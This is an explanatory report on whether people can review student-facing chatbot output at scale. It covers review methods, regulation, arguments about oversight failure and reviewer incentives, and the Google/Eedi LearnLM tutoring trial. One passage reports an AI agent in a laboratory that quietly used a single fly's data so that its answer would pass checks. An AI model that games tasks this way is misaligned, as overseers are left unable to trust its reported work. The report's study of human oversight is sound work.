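# Is Human Review of Chatbot Output Feasible at Educational Scale?

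## What there is to review, and four ways to review it

A student-facing chatbot is an AI system that replies to students, such as a mathematics tutor, a homework helper, or a general assistant on a school or university account. Most run on large language models, programs that generate text by repeatedly predicting what should come next. These chatbots answer at any hour and on almost any subject, and their mistakes read as smoothly as their correct answers. Many education authorities and lawmakers therefore want a person to oversee the output. The most literal form of oversight is human review, in which a person reads what the chatbot has written, judges it, and acts on that judgement.

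Whether people can keep reviewing chatbot output depends heavily on its volume. Mote (2026), who runs the education non-profit InnovateEDU, told a US Senate subcommittee that about 86% of students use generative AI in their schoolwork. She said much of this use began as a personal habit, without a school buying or piloting the tool. A school can review only the chatbots whose records it can access, so consumer apps on students' own phones usually fall outside all the schemes described below.

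### From question to reply

In an invented exchange, a thirteen-year-old has to solve 3(x − 4) = 18. She types that she rewrote it as 3x − 4 = 18 and got x = 22/3, and asks if that is right. The software typically sends the model her message, the vendor's standing instructions (give hints before answers, keep to mathematics), and the conversation so far. The model generates a reply, a filter may check it for banned content, and the reply appears on her screen a few seconds later.

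The reply is a draft until it reaches the screen, and no person sees the draft unless the vendor has built in a stop at that point. A good draft would ask her what the 3 outside the bracket multiplies. She tries again, gets 3x − 12 = 18 and then x = 10, and the chatbot confirms it. Those four messages are one conversation, which tutoring studies often call a session.

### Four kinds of fault

A fault is anything a reviewer is meant to catch. The simplest kind is a factual error. If the chatbot writes that 3 times 4 is 7, anyone who can multiply will see the error from that message alone. If it replies "yes, that's right" to x = 22/3, the reviewer also needs the original equation and has to solve it. In chemistry or history, the reviewer needs to know the subject. Students can't be relied on to catch these errors. Mote cited research in which users accepted a chatbot's deliberately wrong answers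 80% of the time.

A chatbot can teach badly without saying anything false. Suppose it answers the girl's question with a full, correct worked solution, and she copies it out. The Department for Education's *Generative AI*, which sets out England's product safety standards for AI in schools, tells developers to start with hints or partial steps and to show a full solution only after the learner has made a genuine attempt. To decide whether her first try was genuine, a reviewer has to read her earlier messages, and should also know what the teacher wanted from the exercise. The same reply might be appropriate when a class is going over old material, which the standards allow as an exception. Two competent teachers could mark the reply differently, so any figure for how often a chatbot teaches badly will depend partly on who does the marking.

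Reviewing for harmful content takes less subject knowledge and more knowledge of the school's rules and the student's age. One message is usually enough to identify the harm, as when a conversation drifts from algebra to dieting and the chatbot offers tips for skipping meals. Misspellings, abbreviations and other languages make harmful content harder to detect, and under England's standards, filters should handle all of them.

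A chatbot can also miss a sign that a student is at risk. Suppose the girl writes that the test doesn't matter because she won't be here next week, and the chatbot goes back to explaining the bracket. Its reply contains no error and no offensive word. She may be going on holiday, but a reviewer who reads her earlier messages might find that she began at two in the morning, has refused three times to stop, and has written that no one will help. The Department for Education lists late-night spikes in use, refusals to end a session and phrases of isolation among the signs of distress that a product should detect. A reviewer needs weeks of records, not just one conversation, to see a spike in use, and should ideally know the student a little to interpret it.

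So no single reviewer is well placed for all four. A mathematics graduate reading one draft at a time can correct the arithmetic but miss the remark about next week, while the school's safeguarding lead may catch the remark but be unable to judge the algebra.

### Four forms of review

Under pre-send approval, a person approves, edits or replaces each draft before the student sees it. Many people imagine this when they hear that a human checks the AI, and the World Economic Forum's opinion article *The oversight paradox* describes company policies that promise it to customers. Of the four methods, only this one lets a reviewer stop a faulty reply before it reaches the student. However, the student has to wait while the reviewer reads, and the reviewer sees only the conversation so far. Even a careful reviewer of the third message will miss a sign of distress that only becomes clear at the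 tenth.

With live monitoring, replies reach students without waiting for review. A person watches conversations as they happen and can step in by typing a correction, closing the chat or walking over to the student's desk. The student may already have read a faulty reply by then, but the reviewer can still prevent the next one, or the half hour of wrong practice that would have followed.

With flagged review, screening software, which can be anything from a word list to a second language model, scores messages or conversations and passes only some of them to a person to read. The person normally reads them after the chatbot's reply has gone out. That may be too late to help much with a wrong sum, but an alert that reaches a trained adult within minutes can still avert the worst outcome for a student in danger, even when the chatbot's reply was a failure. Some products also let the software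 block a message, which prevents a fault but involves no human review.

In a sampled audit, people read a chosen fraction of finished conversations to estimate how often something goes wrong. Most students' conversations never enter the sample, and those that do are over long before anyone reads them. The benefit goes to later students, if the vendor fixes what the auditors find or the school withdraws the product.

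### Prevalence, hits and false alarms

Comparing these arrangements requires three terms. Prevalence is the share of reviewed items that contain a fault. The hit rate is the share of faults that a reviewer or screener catches. A false alarm is a sound item marked as a fault. The table applies all three to a screener that scores 10,000 conversations. All its counts are assumed, to keep the arithmetic easy.

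| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contains a fault | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Sound | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 575 | 9,425 | 10,000 |

The prevalence of faults is 100 in 10,000 conversations, or 1%. The screener catches 80 of the 100 faults, a hit rate of 80%. It also raises 495 false alarms, which is 5% of the sound conversations. A person who reads all 575 flagged conversations will find a fault in about one of every seven. This is more because faults are rare than because the software is poor. Sound conversations outnumber faulty ones by 99 to 1, so even a low false-alarm rate produces many false alarms. If only 10 of the 10,000 conversations contained a fault and the screener kept the same rates, the person would read about 508 conversations to find 8 faults.

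Prevalence also depends on which conversations are counted and whether the unit is a conversation or a reply, so a prevalence figure means little without both details. In the table, it is 1% across all conversations, about 14% among those flagged and roughly 0.2% among those that nobody reads. If each conversation has ten replies and each faulty conversation has one bad reply, then a prevalence of 1% by conversation is 0.1% by reply.

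The 20 missed faults are hard for a school to count. It can count the false alarms by reading the flagged output, but it cannot compute the hit rate without some way to find the faults the screener missed.

### What rules and guidance ask for

The nearest thing to a general legal duty of review is Article 14 of the EU AI Act (European Commission, *Article 14*, incorporating amendments up to 27 July 2026). It covers only systems that the Act classes as high-risk. Providers must design these so that people can oversee them effectively during use, with measures "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use". The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, stay alert to their own tendency to over-rely on it, override its output and stop it. The article doesn't require anyone to read a set share of outputs. It sets a number of reviewers only for remote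 biometric identification: two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions in areas such as policing and border control. For everything else, the amount of review is a matter of judgement. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025), a position paper, describes possible tests ranging from a simple checklist to costly experiments that measure whether oversight works.

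A tutoring chatbot will mostly fall outside the Article 14 duty, at least as the Commission reads the law. According to Limante (2026), the high-risk uses in education listed in Annex III of the Act are deciding admission, evaluating learning outcomes, assessing the level of education a person should receive, and detecting prohibited behaviour during tests. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published for consultation on 19 May, confine the evaluation of learning outcomes to evaluation that counts towards a grade or qualification. Under the draft, tutoring systems that give personalised feedback "should not be classified as high-risk". On this reading, the chatbot that helped with the bracket carries no Article 14 duty. It would carry one if it also wrote end-of-unit reports with grades in them and the teacher drew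 on those reports for final marks. The European Commission's *Education and vocational training* page gives a nearly identical case as an example of a high-risk system.

The Act's wording, however, covers evaluation whose results "steer the learning process", which arguably includes an adaptive tutor that picks the next exercise from the last answer. The Commission's narrower reading is still a draft, and a court could disagree with it. Under the guidelines, a provider also cannot take a system out of the high-risk class just by adding a human reviewer. Schools have time, because lawmakers postponed the Annex III rules, which now begin to apply on 2 December 2027, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026.

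England has set more detailed product standards, aimed mainly at developers and suppliers. The Department for Education first published them in January 2025 and extended them on 19 January 2026. Products should log prompts and responses, alert local supervisors when a student seeks harmful material or discloses something worrying, and notify the school's designated safeguarding lead of troubling patterns. In the terms used above, this is flagged review, with the vendor's software as the screener. The department wants filtering to work "effectively and reliably" but doesn't specify a hit rate. It does not tell schools what share of replies a person should read, and it asks that reports on access to prohibited content avoid putting too much burden on local supervisors. Teacher approval appears only as an option before a student switches from a coaching mode to one that gives out full solutions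 more readily. The teacher approves the change of mode but doesn't review the messages that follow before the student sees them.

Guidance in the United States varies by state and city. The Illinois State Board of Education's *Artificial Intelligence Guidance* (2026), issued in June, adopts the motto "trust but verify". For AI in student services such as counselling triage, it calls for safety and fairness reviews "predicated upon human oversight", but that passage does not specify how much oversight is enough. The guidance is firmer about decisions on individual students. As Illinois Lawyer Now's *ISBE Has Issued 408 Pages of AI Guidance* (2026) quotes it, AI should not independently decide special education eligibility or discipline "without documented human review". This safeguard protects students from automated decisions but has little bearing on a chatbot's explanation of brackets.

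New York City has mainly reduced how much there is to oversee. In March, New York City Public Schools (2026) issued guidance that stressed human judgement of AI-produced materials. By September, *Mayor Mamdani and Chancellor Samuels Put Students First* (New York City Mayor's Office, 2026) had announced a one-year moratorium on student-facing generative AI up to eighth grade, with pilots for at most 50,000 high school students. Klein (2026) reported in Education Week that Los Angeles, the country's second-largest district, had also adopted a moratorium.

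All use in the New York pilots must take place "under the direct supervision of a trained educator", which is as close as any of these policies comes to live monitoring. The announcement does not specify the number of students per educator or require the educator to read the conversations. In *A Note from Chancellor Samuels*, the schools chancellor says he expects the tools to let a teacher concentrate on one small group while the other students work independently with support from the software. That teacher is in the room and can answer a raised hand, but is not reading what the chatbot writes to the rest of the class.

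## Three views on whether human review can work

The rules leave schools and vendors to decide how much chatbot output a person should read, and people disagree about the answer. Many teachers and tutoring researchers want a person to check the output before the student sees it. Companies that monitor school accounts, and some independent supporters of auditing, want people to read only the output that software flags or that is picked as part of a sample. Several researchers who study oversight in other workplaces think human review is a weak safeguard, and that relying on it excuses bad systems.

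### A person between the chatbot and the student

The case begins with schools' duty to children. Adults choose consumer apps and can stop using them if the answers are bad, but a thirteen-year-old uses the chatbot her school gave her and hasn't yet learned enough to doubt its answers. The Massachusetts Teachers Association's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and EdTech* (2026), a campaign toolkit from a union of 117,000 educators, describes a responsibility to protect students' cognitive development, social and emotional growth, well-being and data. Given that responsibility, an error rate that an office would tolerate may be too high for a classroom.

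Teachers also have knowledge of their students that a chatbot lacks. EdSurge's *Why a Teacher in the Loop Isn’t Optional in the Classroom* describes a study in which seven middle school mathematics teachers, with 521 students between them, used ChatGPT to personalise word problems. The teachers repeatedly had to fix the results. A problem about a specific video game worked where one about video games in general did not. These teachers were preparing material, not reviewing students' chats, but a reviewer would need the same knowledge to judge whether a hint suits a particular child.

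*AI Tutoring is Not a Monolith*, an August 2026 brief from Stanford's National Student Support Accelerator, ranks kinds of tutoring by "relational intensity", the depth and consistency of the human connection. Intensive tutoring by people, with at most four students to a tutor and preferably the same tutor throughout, produces gains of three to more than 15 months of learning. The SCALE Initiative's *Homework Helper or AI Tutor?*, from the same group, puts the average effect at 0.29 to 0.37 standard deviations, enough to move a student from the 50th percentile to between the 61st and 64th. There is less evidence for tutoring with less human contact. In trials across two districts, 40% to 47% of students left to work alone never used the AI platform, and those who did averaged two to five minutes a week.

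Finally, someone has to be accountable for what the chatbot tells a child. In *LAAF*, a review of research on accountability for language models, Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) observe that organisations routinely use these systems without a named accountable person, a record of how an output was produced, or a way to correct it. A teacher who approves a draft becomes the named person, so parents know whom to ask, and a log of her approval provides part of the record.

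Together, these premises call for a person to review the reply before it is sent, while she can still change it. The American Federation of Teachers' *Key Principles for Using Artificial Intelligence* (2025), written for higher education, states the underlying conviction that learning "takes place between human beings". Some sellers agree. *Humans in the Loop*, from Third Space Learning, which sells an AI mathematics tutor, argues that AI tutoring is effective only when humans guide it.

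The evidence on relationships supports this conclusion less well than it first appears to. It comes mostly from people who teach, whereas a reviewer who approves drafts for students she has never met has no relationship with them. In the two-district trials, check-ins by people supporting an AI tutor raised engagement but did not improve reading achievement. The National Student Support Accelerator credits supervision with keeping lessons aligned to the curriculum in the British trial run by the tutoring company Eedi with Google. It doesn't claim that oversight alone produces learning gains, and the SCALE Initiative accepts that more human contact doesn't always make a tool better. Review also takes effort, and Candace Walkington, who led the word-problem study, told EdSurge that the effort of adapting ChatGPT's output had not shrunk in three years, even with training.

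Cost alone does not defeat this position, because someone who holds it can accept that no district could staff such review and conclude that the district shouldn't offer the chatbot. The Massachusetts Teachers Association wants AI kept out of public education until people fully understand the risks, and it gives school committees a model resolution for a moratorium on student-facing AI. *Why California teachers want a statewide pause on AI in classrooms* (2026), a guest commentary in CalMatters, calls for a moratorium until educators have training and the state has stronger privacy protections. For these teachers, proof that full review is unaffordable would be a reason for fewer chatbots, not for lighter review. Students would then go without whatever help those chatbots would have given them, and nobody yet knows how much that is.

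### Reading only what is flagged or sampled

Supporters of selective review point out that most conversations are harmless. In the assumed table of 10,000 conversations above, a reviewer who read everything would find one fault per hundred conversations, while one who read only the 575 flagged conversations would find about one in every seven. The kind of reviewer who read only flagged conversations would find 80 of the 100 faults with less than 6% of the reading. These figures assume that reviewers miss no faults in what they read.

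Companies such as Gaggle and GoGuardian sell schools software that scans students' activity for signs of danger and alerts staff. They profit when schools accept this reasoning, so their claims should be tested, but the reasoning could still be right. England's Department for Education takes a similar approach and has no product to sell. In its *Education secretary speech at global AI safety summit*, the minister said the department's product standards make sure "pupils are directed to human support" when they need it. Staff can then spend their time talking to the student in trouble instead of reading several hundred sound chatbot explanations of fractions.

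A second premise is that people can tell where trouble is likely. Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine, advises organisations to prefer AI that is predictably strong at some tasks and predictably weak at others, because people can then concentrate their checking on the weak tasks. They would decide when to trust the AI instead of checking everything. A school, for example, might read more of the conversations about a newly added subject and fewer of those about multiplication.

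Supporters propose audits to address the remaining worry, which is faults that no software flags. A random sample also covers unflagged conversations, so it can provide some information about the 20 faults the screener missed in the table. Passi and Singh independently support auditing in *The Oversight Fallacy*, a July 2026 primer from the research institute Data & Society. They want organisations that adopt AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks with software tools, to insist on access to incident records, rights to independent assessment and clear rules on data retention. They write that auditability "should not depend on vendor goodwill". A school can't draw a sample at all if it buys a chatbot without the right to export its conversations.

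With selective review, it is hard to choose which answers to flag. Chaturvedi and colleagues give an example in which a reference source supports three of an answer's four claims, for a score of 0.75. A person would review that answer if the organisation's threshold were 0.85, but not if it were 0.70. They call the choice of threshold an accountability decision and want the organisation to record its justification. Another screening method asks the model the same question ten times and treats disagreement among the answers as a warning, but it can't catch an error that the model repeats confidently every time. Unreviewed errors may therefore include some that a student would find especially convincing.

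### Human review as a weak safeguard

Sceptics have several objections to decision-makers' common assumption that adding human oversight puts them in a "safe harbor", a phrase Zanardelli (2025) uses in *Navigating the safe harbor paradox in human-machine systems*.

Passi and Singh argue that a reviewer can intervene usefully and in time only if she knows what the system can and can't do, sees enough of what it is doing, and has real control over it. They observe that builders tend to provide control but neglect the other two, because a confirmation prompt is easier to add than a usable account of what the system has done. Oversight is then nominal, because a reviewer who can't tell when to press the pause button is in no position to prevent a failure. When something goes wrong, she becomes what the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls a "moral crumple zone", a person who takes the blame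 for a failure that others shaped.

Passi and Singh draw on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory. In one task there, an AI agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. It should have averaged each fly's speed and then averaged across the group, but it used only one fly, whose speeds happened to be close enough to the group's for the answer to pass. The team discovered the shortcut only when it went through the agent's steps. Passi and Singh also cite a study of a five-agent system in which a simple question about presidents' birthplaces generated 90 messages between the agents, leaving a log of 7,230 words to check.

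A school chatbot is easier to oversee in one respect, because its replies are short enough for a teacher to see in full. Tutoring still has a close parallel to the fly case, which is a full worked solution that is correct but comes too early to teach the student anything. A reviewer may well approve that solution if the approval screen shows only the draft.

Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, makes a related argument about public officials. He warns that policymakers may "confuse human presence with human judgment". He reports from his own research that people come to rely more on tools designed for speed and then get worse at noticing even obvious errors. If that happens to reviewers in schools, their review becomes what he calls "procedural theater".

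A further objection is that review excuses bad systems. If a promised reviewer is enough to get a product approved, the vendor has less reason to fix it and the school has less reason to reject it. Naming a responsible person may not help either. In *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations*, a theoretical study of who should pay when AI output causes harm, De Chiara, Manna and Singh find that making operators liable can be desirable only if it leads them to monitor the system. Holding a teacher accountable does not make students safer if she has no time to read what she approves. This is a serious problem for the argument that someone must be responsible, because the person named may be unable to act.

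### Why attention costs more as the chatbot improves

Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, professors at Wharton, make an economic argument that applies even to capable reviewers. They argue that the more reliable the AI is, the more it costs to keep a person checking it, and they call this the human-AI contracting paradox. Yin, Su and Li (2026) give a short, general version of the argument in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*.

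Suppose the chatbot's draft is wrong with probability p. The reviewer chooses an effort level e between 0 and 1. Effort places a burden c(e) on her, and each extra bit adds more than the last. She catches an error with probability q(e), and with no effort she passes the draft on as it is. A wrong reply gets through only if the chatbot errs and she misses it, so the share of correct replies is 1 − p(1 − q(e)).

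Her employer can't observe effort and pays a reward R for each reply that turns out to be correct. She chooses the effort at which a little more would gain her as much as it costs:

R × p × q′(e) = c′(e)

Here q′(e) is the extra chance of catching an error from a little more effort, and c′(e) is the extra burden that effort puts on her. She gains from extra effort only when the draft is wrong, which happens with probability p, and a better chatbot lowers p. To keep her effort constant as p falls, the employer has to raise R in proportion to 1/p.

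In a simple specification from Yin and colleagues, q(e) = e and c(e) = e²/2, so the rule becomes e = R × p. The table applies this rule to a reviewer who catches half of all errors (e = 0.5), using assumed error rates. Payments are in the same arbitrary units as the cost of effort, which is 0.125 per reply when e = 0.5.

| Share of drafts that are wrong | Reward needed per correct reply | Average pay per reply |
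|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5 | 4.75 |
| 1% | 50 | 49.75 |
| 0.1% | 500 | 499.75 |

The reward in the last row has to be enormous because the reviewer would collect it 99.9% of the time even if she read nothing, not because she finds the work any harder.

Better payment rules help, but only up to a point. Yin and colleagues prove that under any scheme based only on whether final answers are correct, including spot checks and bonuses for overall accuracy, the cost grows without limit as p approaches zero. The minimum cost they prove for these schemes rises much more slowly than the simple reward. For a risk-neutral reviewer, it grows with the logarithm of 1/p, so it would only triple between the first and last rows of the table, while the simple reward rises a hundredfold. A real scheme may cost more than this minimum.

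Leaders who face this cost may rationally delay adopting the AI, do without a reviewer and accept some failures, or choose a less reliable system that keeps people engaged, according to Knowledge at Wharton's partly AI-generated summary of the research. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) extends the analysis to workers who misjudge how capable the AI is, which matters because a reviewer's effort depends on how often she expects to find a problem.

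The reviewer in the model cares only about money and effort, and the employer can't fine her because payments never fall below zero. Teachers have other motives. The Wharton summary asserts that professional norms alone won't sustain attention when AI rarely fails, though it offers no evidence from schools. But a salaried teacher gets no reward per correct reply, so in the model she has no financial reason to check the replies, and her attention has to come from conscience, habit or supervision.

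### When volume exceeds capacity

The capacity argument is that even able and willing reviewers may not have enough time. In *Flow-by-Flow*, Naito (2026) expresses this limit as V × L ≤ C, where V is the number of items that need review in a period, L is the reviewer time each item takes at the required depth, and C is the reviewer time available. If a week's conversations need 200 hours of review and the staff have 100, they must either leave half unread or give each one half the time it needs.

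Both responses lower the share of faults that reviewers catch, and the drop may not show in the records. Suppose 10,000 conversations contain 100 faults. If reviewers catch 80% of them, they log 80 and miss 20. If overload cuts that rate to 40%, they log 40 and miss 60. A principal who looks only at the log would see the number of faults halve. Naito concludes that review becomes nominal once volume stays above capacity.

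Hiring more reviewers only delays overload if volume keeps compounding. When the load grows by 30% a year and capacity is otherwise fixed, doubling the staff delays overload by 2.6 years. A permanent 95% cut in the load, roughly what the screener in the earlier table would achieve, delays it by 11.4 years, which is a long time for a school system. An audit with a fixed sample size avoids the problem because the auditor decides how much to read.

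Naito cites evidence from patent offices, where examiners searched less, granted more patents and granted weaker ones when promotions left them fewer hours per application. But he calls his inequality an uncalibrated hypothesis, and he limits it to fields where errors do severe harm, no mechanical check can establish correctness and anyone may submit. Schools meet these conditions only in part. Enrolment is fixed, a school can cap messages or switch the chatbot off at night, and a calculator can check much of the algebra. But fixed enrolment doesn't limit how many messages each student sends, and a missed sign of self-harm is as severe as any error he discusses.

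### The reply: badly designed review

Defenders of review reply that these arguments apply to reviewers who have too much to read, too little information and no reason to stay alert, and that all three conditions can be changed. The best evidence for this comes from Yin and colleagues, who offer a remedy for the paradox they prove. The employer plants known errors in a small share of the items and pays the reviewer a bonus for each one corrected. The reviewer's effort then depends on how often planted errors appear and how large the bonus is, not on the chatbot's own error rate. In the example above, planting errors in 5% of drafts with a bonus of 10 would produce the same effort for an average of 0.25 units per reply, compared with 499.75 in the table's last row. The planted errors have to look like real ones, and in a school the software would also have to block any that the reviewer missed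 from reaching students.

The sceptics propose much of the redesign. Passi and Singh hold that human oversight of agents will always be necessary, and want employers to assign it only to people who have the time, training, authority and expertise it requires. Spatola would test whether people can still detect failures after long exposure to a tool. Naito would cap reviewers' hours and carry unfinished work over to the next period, so that overload leads to a queue instead of careless reading. A queue is tolerable in an audit, but when reviewers must approve each reply before it is sent, it leaves students waiting for help with their homework.

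The reply shows that human review can work, but not that schools will get the kind that does. Chaturvedi and colleagues screened 4,512 records and reviewed 122 studies, whose authors often invoke human oversight without saying who reviews, on what evidence and with what authority to overrule. The authors also argue for most safeguards without measuring them. If well-designed review costs more than schools will pay, the sceptics are right about the review students actually get.

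### Where the views part

Much of this disagreement depends on measurable facts, the most basic of which is reviewer hours. If a district can afford to have people read everything, the capacity argument is much weaker there. If it can't, the teachers' unions have grounds to withhold the chatbot, and supporters of selective review have grounds to read less. Delay counts mainly against pre-send approval, because a student who waits too long for a hint may give up or open another app. Reviewers' attention matters under every scheme, but most where they read a great deal and find almost nothing.

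A bonus can keep a reviewer attentive, but she still needs to know enough chemistry to see when a fluent explanation is wrong. The case for flags depends on how many faults the software catches and how many false alarms staff must read to find them. The case for samples depends on whether staff can find the faults that matter in the number of conversations they have the resources to review. Some of those faults may be so rare that a sample of several hundred contains none.

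## What happened when tutors approved every message

*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), by a team from Google and Eedi, reports the most detailed classroom test of pre-send approval so far. Over seven weeks in May and June 2025, 17 tutors reviewed all 3,617 messages that an AI model drafted for students aged 13 to 15 at five UK secondary schools, which already used Eedi's mathematics platform. The tutors were qualified teachers, and ten had taught for more than ten years, so the trial gave pre-send approval a good chance of working.

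### How the trial worked

The 165 students used Eedi in mathematics lessons for an hour a week. The platform sets short units of multiple-choice questions, and each wrong option matches a known misconception. When a student got the first question of a unit wrong, the platform offered help and then asked the same question again.

The trial assigned that help at random on two levels. First, it assigned 91 students to receive only written hints and 74 to receive tutoring by text chat. Then, each time a student in the tutoring group started a session, the platform randomly chose between a tutor working alone and a tutor supervising LearnLM, a Google model trained further for teaching. The same student could therefore have both kinds of session, so the comparison between them depends little on which students were stronger to begin with. However, this design can't measure the effect of months of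 one kind of tutoring.

In a supervised session, LearnLM received the question, the student's wrong answer and an explanation of the likely misconception. It was told to ask short guiding questions, one at a time, without giving the answer away. The tutor approved each draft, edited it or wrote a new message. She was supposed to keep revising until she would be happy to send the message as her own. Students saw the same chat window in both kinds of session, and had agreed beforehand that their tutors might use AI support.

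Approving these messages was a much narrower job than reviewing a general homework chatbot. The tutor already knew the question, the right answer and the student's probable mistake, and the messages were usually a line or two long. She was also on call for these lessons, so nobody had to find a reviewer late at night.

### What the tutors changed

Tutors sent 2,691 drafts (74.4%) unchanged. The share rises to 76.4% with the drafts in which they changed only one or two characters, usually to remove an emoji. A press release from Eedi gives 82.3% for the same category, but the counts in the trial report support the lower figure. Among the 926 drafts that tutors edited or rewrote, the median change was 59 characters, or roughly ten words.

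Tutors most often edited messages for pacing, which accounted for 44.3% of edits. LearnLM tended to keep asking questions after the student had understood. One tutor described the typical reaction as "No, I've got it. I know what I'm doing. Can I go now?" Another 19.5% of edits adjusted the tone, for example by greeting a student whom the tutor had helped before. The main text of the report presents pacing and tone as the two chief reasons, but an appendix lists a third that was more common than tone. These edits, 33.6% of the total, made a message clearer or corrected its facts or context. In one of them, LearnLM had asked what subtracting 0 from 20 meant "in this context", and the tutor asked instead how many students were in the class.

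Those percentages of the 926 changed drafts come to about 410 edits for pacing, 311 for clarity and 181 for tone. Bad teaching counts as a fault, so if every edit for pacing or clarity fixed one, about 20% of all drafts were faulty. That figure may be too high, because a tutor may reword a message that was already good enough. The later audit found five factual errors, or about one draft in 700, so the tutors were mostly improving the teaching and rarely correcting the mathematics.

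They also found something to change in one of every four drafts, which gave them a steady reason to keep reading that a reviewer who finds nothing to fix in hundreds of drafts would lack. The report gives one approval rate for the whole seven weeks, so it is unclear whether the tutors edited less as they came to trust the model. Their trust may have grown, since their average comfort with AI tools rose from 3.4 to 3.9 out of 5 and one tutor said she became disappointed when a session came without AI suggestions.

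### What the safety audit covered

Google and Eedi report no harmful drafts and five factual errors (0.1%) among the 3,617 drafts. The audit procedure they describe is narrower than the report's results section and Eedi's press release suggest. The results section refers to an audit of "the full corpus", and the press release to a full audit of all AI-generated messages.

After the trial, the team counted 2,691 drafts that tutors had approved without changes. For the 926 changed drafts, it compared each original with the message the tutor had sent. Another AI model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, suggested a reason for each change, and researchers turned those suggestions into a list of categories. Two expert tutors checked every pair and flagged any harmful or incorrect content. All five reported errors come from drafts that a tutor had already changed. The report does not describe a second reading of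 the unchanged drafts.

The five errors the tutors caught are therefore no guide to how many they missed. If the tutors caught every factual error, none reached a student. If they caught half, five did, and if they caught one in five, twenty did. These rates are assumptions, and the published data fit all of them equally well. Even at the lowest rate, fewer than 1% of LearnLM's drafts would have contained an error, so the model may well have been as accurate as the report suggests. But before relying on reviewers, a school would need to know what share of errors they catch, and that remains unknown.

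A faulty draft may differ from a sound one by only a character or a word. In one message, LearnLM asked a student, "So you're saying the highest common factor of 6 and 9 is 2?" and the tutor changed the 2 to a 3. In another, the draft called option D "Certain", which the tutor corrected to "Impossible". A reviewer could easily pass either message unless she checked it against the question and the student's answer. Most one-character edits removed an emoji, but the first correction here fixed a mathematical error. The headline figure of 76.4% still counts that draft as approved with "minimal" edits.

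The finding of no harm has the same gap. If the chatbot missed a sign of distress, it would probably answer the worrying remark with an ordinary question about factors. A tutor who also missed the remark would have approved the draft, and the audit as described would not have rechecked it. Students also had little occasion to make such remarks, because the sessions were short, took place in class and dealt with one wrong answer. Even a complete audit that found no harm could not rule out harms too rare to appear in a few thousand messages.

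The size of the evidence is also easy to overstate. Eedi's *AI in Education #7*, an article based on an interview with the company's behavioural scientist Bibi Groot, reports no safeguarding issues in "over 3,000 conversations", but the 3,617 items were messages. The main learning analysis covers 467 supervised sessions, which do not include those that students requested themselves.

Google and Eedi could still fill much of the gap by giving a random few hundred of the approved drafts to teachers who had not seen them. This is possible because the platform logged every draft and every decision. In a new trial, they could also plant errors in the drafts.

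### What the students learned

The team measured learning in three ways, all from students' ordinary work on the platform. The table shows the estimated success rates, adjusted for students' earlier performance. Each range in brackets is a 95% credible interval, which has a 95% chance of containing the true rate if the statistical model is right.

| After a wrong answer | Written hint | Tutor alone | Tutor supervising LearnLM |
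|---|---|---|---|
| Correct when retrying the same question | 65.4% (63.8 to 66.9) | 91.2% (88.5 to 93.6) | 93.0% (90.4 to 95.3) |
| Correct on any later question in the unit | 86.8% (85.7 to 88.0) | 94.9% (92.6 to 96.8) | 95.4% (93.1 to 97.1) |
| Correct on the first question of the next unit | 56.2% (54.2 to 58.2) | 60.7% (55.8 to 65.4) | 66.2% (61.1 to 71.2) |

Within a unit, both kinds of tutoring clearly beat a written hint and worked about equally well. The result that drew most attention, in the last row, is how well students applied what they had learned to a new topic. Students in supervised LearnLM sessions did better than those taught by tutors working alone by 5.5 percentage points, but the interval for that difference runs from −1.4 to +12.4, so the data are compatible with no advantage, or even a small disadvantage. The team puts the probability of some advantage at 93.6%. That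 makes a larger trial worthwhile but doesn't settle the matter, particularly because the measure is a single question answered on the same day.

In the press release, Eedi's chief executive called the research "the first definitive proof" that AI can safely deliver tutoring of this quality at scale. But when the company announced its second trial in *Launched*, it described the same findings as "signposts, not conclusions", which is much closer to what the interval supports.

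Two features of the design could have distorted the comparison. Several tutors said they had learned new ways of questioning from LearnLM, and if they used these when working alone, the measured gap would be too small. Students could also cancel a session before the first message arrived, and the analysis counts those cases as written hints. The report doesn't include the number of such cases, so it is unclear how often students gave up waiting for a person.

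A bigger limitation of the case for human review is that no student used LearnLM without a tutor approving its messages. The trial compared tutors who had AI drafts with tutors who had none, so it can't separate the effect of the approval from the effect of the drafts. Groot tentatively attributes the transfer gain to the drafts. She thinks the human tutors diagnosed a misconception and fixed it quickly, while LearnLM made students reason it out. If she is right, the tutors' most frequent edit, cutting the questioning short, may have kept impatient students engaged or removed some of what helped them.

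Stanford SCALE's *Research Notes* reads the approval rate as a sign that AI can be a reliable instructional tool "on its own". The trial doesn't support that conclusion, because tutors changed a quarter of the drafts and nobody knows how students would have responded to the originals. The same article describes a spring 2024 trial of Tutor CoPilot with about 1,000 elementary school students. The tool shows a tutor three suggested replies to choose from, edit or regenerate. Students whose tutors had it were four percentage points more likely to master a topic, and the gain reached nine points among students of weaker or less experienced tutors. This is good evidence that AI suggestions can help a tutor, but neither trial included a group in which the AI worked alone, so neither can show how much a reviewer adds to a chatbot.

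### How many students one tutor could handle

In the tutors' survey after the trial, 82.4% chose supporting several students at once as LearnLM's most useful feature. The trial couldn't test this properly because tutors switched between supervising LearnLM and tutoring directly within the same lesson, and nobody could separate the time they spent on each. The team therefore ran a small simulation afterwards, which it calls an "informal test".

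Six of the tutors played students and six played tutors. The pretend students opened a new session every minute until the tutor pressed a button marked "HELP" or a student had waited more than a minute without activity. The team then recorded how many sessions were open. Each person playing a tutor did this once while writing every message and once while reviewing LearnLM's drafts.

| | Tutor alone | Tutor supervising LearnLM |
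|---|---|---|
| Sessions open at capacity | 2.3 | 3.5 |
| Average length of a session | 3.9 minutes | 5.1 minutes |
| Estimated sessions per hour | 35.4 | 41.2 |
| Estimated cost per session | £0.997 | £0.861 |

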